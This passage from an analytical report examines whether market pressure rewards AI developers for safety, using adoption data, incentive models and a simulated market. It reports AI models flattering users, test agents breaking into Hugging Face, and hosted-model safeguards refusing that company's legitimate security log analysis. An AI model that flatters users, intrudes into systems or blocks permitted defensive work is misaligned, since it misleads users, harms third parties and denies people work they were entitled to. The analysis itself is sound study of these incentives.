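About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Users also found the accurate version less respectful than the others and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly, so users of the accurate version did not get clearly better emails in return for a less pleasant conversation. Each version had only about 50 users in each study, so the studies could have missed a small advantage for stronger flattery.

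If these results hold in the market, a developer gains little by making an ordinary model more flattering but risks losing approval by making it more accurate. Competition would then keep models about as sycophantic as they are now.

Flattery may improve a developer's reputation for integrity. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people had more confidence in a flattering model's ability, morality and integrity. Surveys that ask users which assistant they trust may therefore partly measure which one agrees with them.

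### Safeguards that turn customers away

Safeguards against misuse mostly protect people the customer will never meet. A developer loses legitimate sales when its safeguards cannot distinguish good customers from bad ones, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's test agents.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models from commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. With AI, the company did in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Z.ai ranked far below OpenAI and Anthropic in that month's AI Safety Index.

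The commercial providers probably lost very little revenue from this one investigation. They could lose more if other companies follow Hugging Face's advice to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. Hugging Face gave that advice partly because of the safeguards on hosted models and partly because using its own machines kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the company. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

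Developers can reduce these losses by checking who their customers are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions exempting trusted users from its filters. An exemption helps a security team that obtained it in advance, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for one.

Containing agents during tests is even harder to sell. Customers receive the same model whether or not the developer contained it during testing, and Ramp's data showed no clear loss of customers after the July intrusions.

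### Was Anthropic's rise a reward for its conduct?

Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer, and its business adoption rate more than doubled between October 2025 and April 2026. In the middle of that period it publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. These figures all predate Ramp's change of method:

| Month | Businesses on Ramp paying Anthropic | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | +2.1 points |
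| December 2025 | 16.7% | +2.4 points over two months |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 points |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | +4.9 points |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | +6.2 points |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | +3.8 points |

Anthropic's growth was already accelerating before the refusal on 26 February. If it had kept gaining 4.9 points a month, as it did in February, it would have reached 34.2% in April, almost exactly the actual figure. If its monthly gain had fallen back to January's 2.8 points, it would have reached 30.0%, 4.4 points below the actual figure, and the dispute or other events that spring could account for the gap. On these assumptions, the dispute explains between almost none and about a fifth of the 20 points Anthropic gained after October.

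Customers' other purchases also suggest that Anthropic's early growth was not a protest against OpenAI. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, about 79% of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI, and both companies were losing roughly 4% of their business customers a month. Most of Anthropic's new customers were adding a second supplier.

OpenAI's rate then slipped only from 35.9% in January to 35.2% in March, the first full month after it signed its own deal with the Pentagon. It fell another 2.9 points in April. Some of the businesses that dropped OpenAI in April may have objected to the deal and waited for their subscriptions to run out, but a boycott would normally be strongest at the start. Ramp also changed its method later, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

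Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reports that Anthropic received more than 73% of spending by first-time AI buyers on Ramp. These buyers had no supplier to leave, so they could easily reward a developer they admired, but they would also have chosen Anthropic if they simply thought it had the best coding tools. OpenAI objected that its large customers do not pay by credit card, although Ramp also counts bills.

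Product quality explains the growth before February better than reputation does. Ramp stressed in its October figures that most business spending on AI developers went to models that engineers use for coding or build into their own products, which is Anthropic's main business. Quality explains the growth in April less completely, because Anthropic gained 3.8 points even though Ramp reported that Claude's users had frequent outages, usage limits and increasingly disappointing results. Anthropic's public stand may have helped, or new customers may have signed up because of Claude's earlier reputation for coding. The growth may also have caused the outages, since Anthropic was short of computing power.

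Ramp named three threats to Anthropic's lead that spring, all concerning what customers get for their money: its incentive to sell customers more tokens than they need, the decline in service, and changes that made its models more expensive to run.

### How much of the harm does a developer pay for?

A simple model shows why a developer may spend too little on protecting outsiders. Suppose an incident does 100 units of harm. Customers suffer 20 of them and make the developer bear that loss by leaving or demanding lower prices. Legal liability adds 10, and only half of all incidents come to light. The developer's expected cost per incident is

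0.5 × (20 + 10) = 15

A safeguard that costs 40 and prevents one such incident would leave society 60 better off. But the developer would be 25 worse off, because it would spend 40 to avoid a cost of 15.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 × (20 + 10) = 15 |
| customers forgive half their loss because the developer ranks high | 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 10 |
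| all the harm falls on outsiders | 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 5 |
| every incident comes to light | 1 × (20 + 10) = 30 |
| the law makes the developer pay for all harm to outsiders | 0.5 × (20 + 80) = 50 |

In this model, a high rank can reduce only the part of the developer's cost that comes from customers. When all the harm falls on outsiders, customers impose no cost, so the developer faces the same cost at any rank. A shield effect would therefore matter most for incidents that hurt customers.

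A developer also has to divide its staff between tasks that bring in sales and tasks that don't. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of choice in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their example, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores has less reason to encourage curiosity, which the tests don't measure. When two tasks compete for the same hours, a worker spends them where an extra hour earns more. Stronger rewards for the measured task can then make the overall result worse, so an employer may do better to pay a fixed salary. Customers can't easily offer a developer a fixed income, because its earnings depend on what it sells.

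Suppose a developer has 100 engineers to divide between capability and containment. On either task, the first engineer is worth almost 10 units to society and each additional one is worth 0.1 less. The best division for society is 50 on each. But if the developer receives the full value of capability and only 15% of the value of containment, it will put n engineers on capability, where

10 − 0.1n = 0.15 × (10 − 0.1 × (100 − n))

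In the solution, about 87 engineers work on capability and 13 on containment. Real developers don't receive the full value of their capability work either, because customers keep some of it. The imbalance may therefore be smaller in practice. A ranking makes the imbalance worse if it raises the reward for capability but not for containment.

### A simulated market

Dave and colleagues built a more elaborate model of the interactions between six developers, an evaluator that runs benchmarks, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 simulated months. Language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others. Customers always follow fixed rules.

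Every month, each developer divides its budget between research, safety and product. Spending on safety lowers the chance of an incident. A developer that devotes 40% of its budget to safety has a bit less than half the risk of one that devotes 10%, if they are otherwise alike. Customers weigh how well a model's abilities match their needs, but also subtract a penalty for incidents:

penalty = severity × 0.7^(months since the incident) × (1 + market share²)

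Severity ranges from 0.01 for a minor incident to 0.20 for a critical one. The initial penalty for a critical incident is 0.20 × 1.36 = 0.27 for a developer with 60% of the market and 0.20 for one with 10%. The penalty then falls by 30% a month, so about half of it remains after two months. Bad news coverage also leads more of a developer's customers to try its rivals.

In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, and the developer finished with about 68% of the market.

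The timing of an incident also mattered. Across 50 runs, a fictional developer called Orion Labs finished with a share of 7% to 81%. In the five runs where a critical incident occurred in month seven, before Orion had built a large share, it finished with 7% to 44%. In the eight runs where its first critical incident came in month 20 or later, it finished with 32% to 73%, close to the 39% to 74% in runs with no critical incident. This suggests that a critical incident does more lasting damage to a developer that is still establishing itself. But the 50 runs contain only ten different histories of incidents, so they can't show how often this would happen.

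Grok is an exception, because xAI had very few business customers at the time of its first scandal and still gained more of them that month.

The simulation cannot show whether customers punish misconduct, because its rules make them do so. The penalty depends on how severe an incident was, and customers apply it in full even when strangers suffered all the harm. Ramp's data after the July intrusions suggest that real businesses react much less to harm suffered by strangers. The rules also make an incident do more damage to a developer with a larger market share, so the simulation can't test whether a leading position protects a developer.

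Dave and colleagues mainly used the simulation to study what happens when evaluators keep their test questions and scoring private. Developers in the simulation direct 80% of their research towards what they think benchmarks reward and 20% towards what customers need. Hiding a test does not by itself make developers work on what customers need. In the runs with language models, scores on three of the 13 benchmarks moved further from customers' satisfaction when the tests became private. The private version of one of these, a clinical reasoning test, gave more credit for general reasoning, where developers were already strong, so scores rose although the models were no more useful to clinicians.

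The researchers call the simulation a "hypothesis generator" because they chose many of its numbers by judgement, including customers' exact needs and what each benchmark rewards. They also cannot change one rule in a real market and hold everything else fixed. They offer the results as ideas for other researchers to test with real data, rather than as forecasts.

### What developers have done under this pressure

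On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its most demanding safety promise, a commitment in its earlier scaling policy to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. It argued that a developer that paused alone would fall behind, leaving those with the weakest protections to set the pace. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

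The incentive model predicts a decision like this, because a developer that pauses alone bears all the losses while everyone shares the benefit. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they noted that the old policy contained an escape clause and gave Anthropic a reason not to admit when a model had reached a dangerous level. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably not keep. The new policy requires regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, though the company still largely judges its own progress.

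Business customers gave no sign of objecting when Anthropic weakened its safety pledge. Its record rise on Ramp came in March, the first full month after the change. Anyone who treats that rise as a reward for refusing the Pentagon has to explain why the same buyers overlooked the weaker pledge, made two days before the refusal, though most of them had probably never heard of it.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for an industry-wide agreement. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to align the new model better and protect it from theft, and it said no incident had prompted the decision. It also planned to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more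 capable ones.

Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up part of its lead without an obvious commercial reward. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival, the pause would use up nearly half of that lead. But OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models in September, which probably meant Anthropic would lose less ground by waiting. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much progress the company gave up.

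Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the steps but argued that they did not go far enough. Lifland thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

### Can safety become a selling point?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that competition can also improve safety. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, because they want to hire the same people.

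This argument is stronger for employees than for customers. Skilled researchers are scarce, often know how a developer behaves, and may accept a worse offer to work somewhere they respect. A developer with a bad record might therefore have to offer higher salaries or fail to recruit the people it wants, and Ramp's adoption rates would not show either effect. Amodei says only that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with customers, and gives no figures for either group. He also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the race.

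Safety is easiest to sell when it protects the buyer. A bank will pay for an agent that does not delete its records, and the same controls may also keep the agent out of other companies' systems. Developers can build safeguards that serve both customers and third parties, as Anthropic did when it let customers store their own data for misuse checks.

Buyers also need to be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. If such evaluators revealed every incident, the developer in the earlier example would face an expected cost of 30 instead of 15. A safeguard that cost 25 would then be worth installing, even if customers cared no more about strangers than before.
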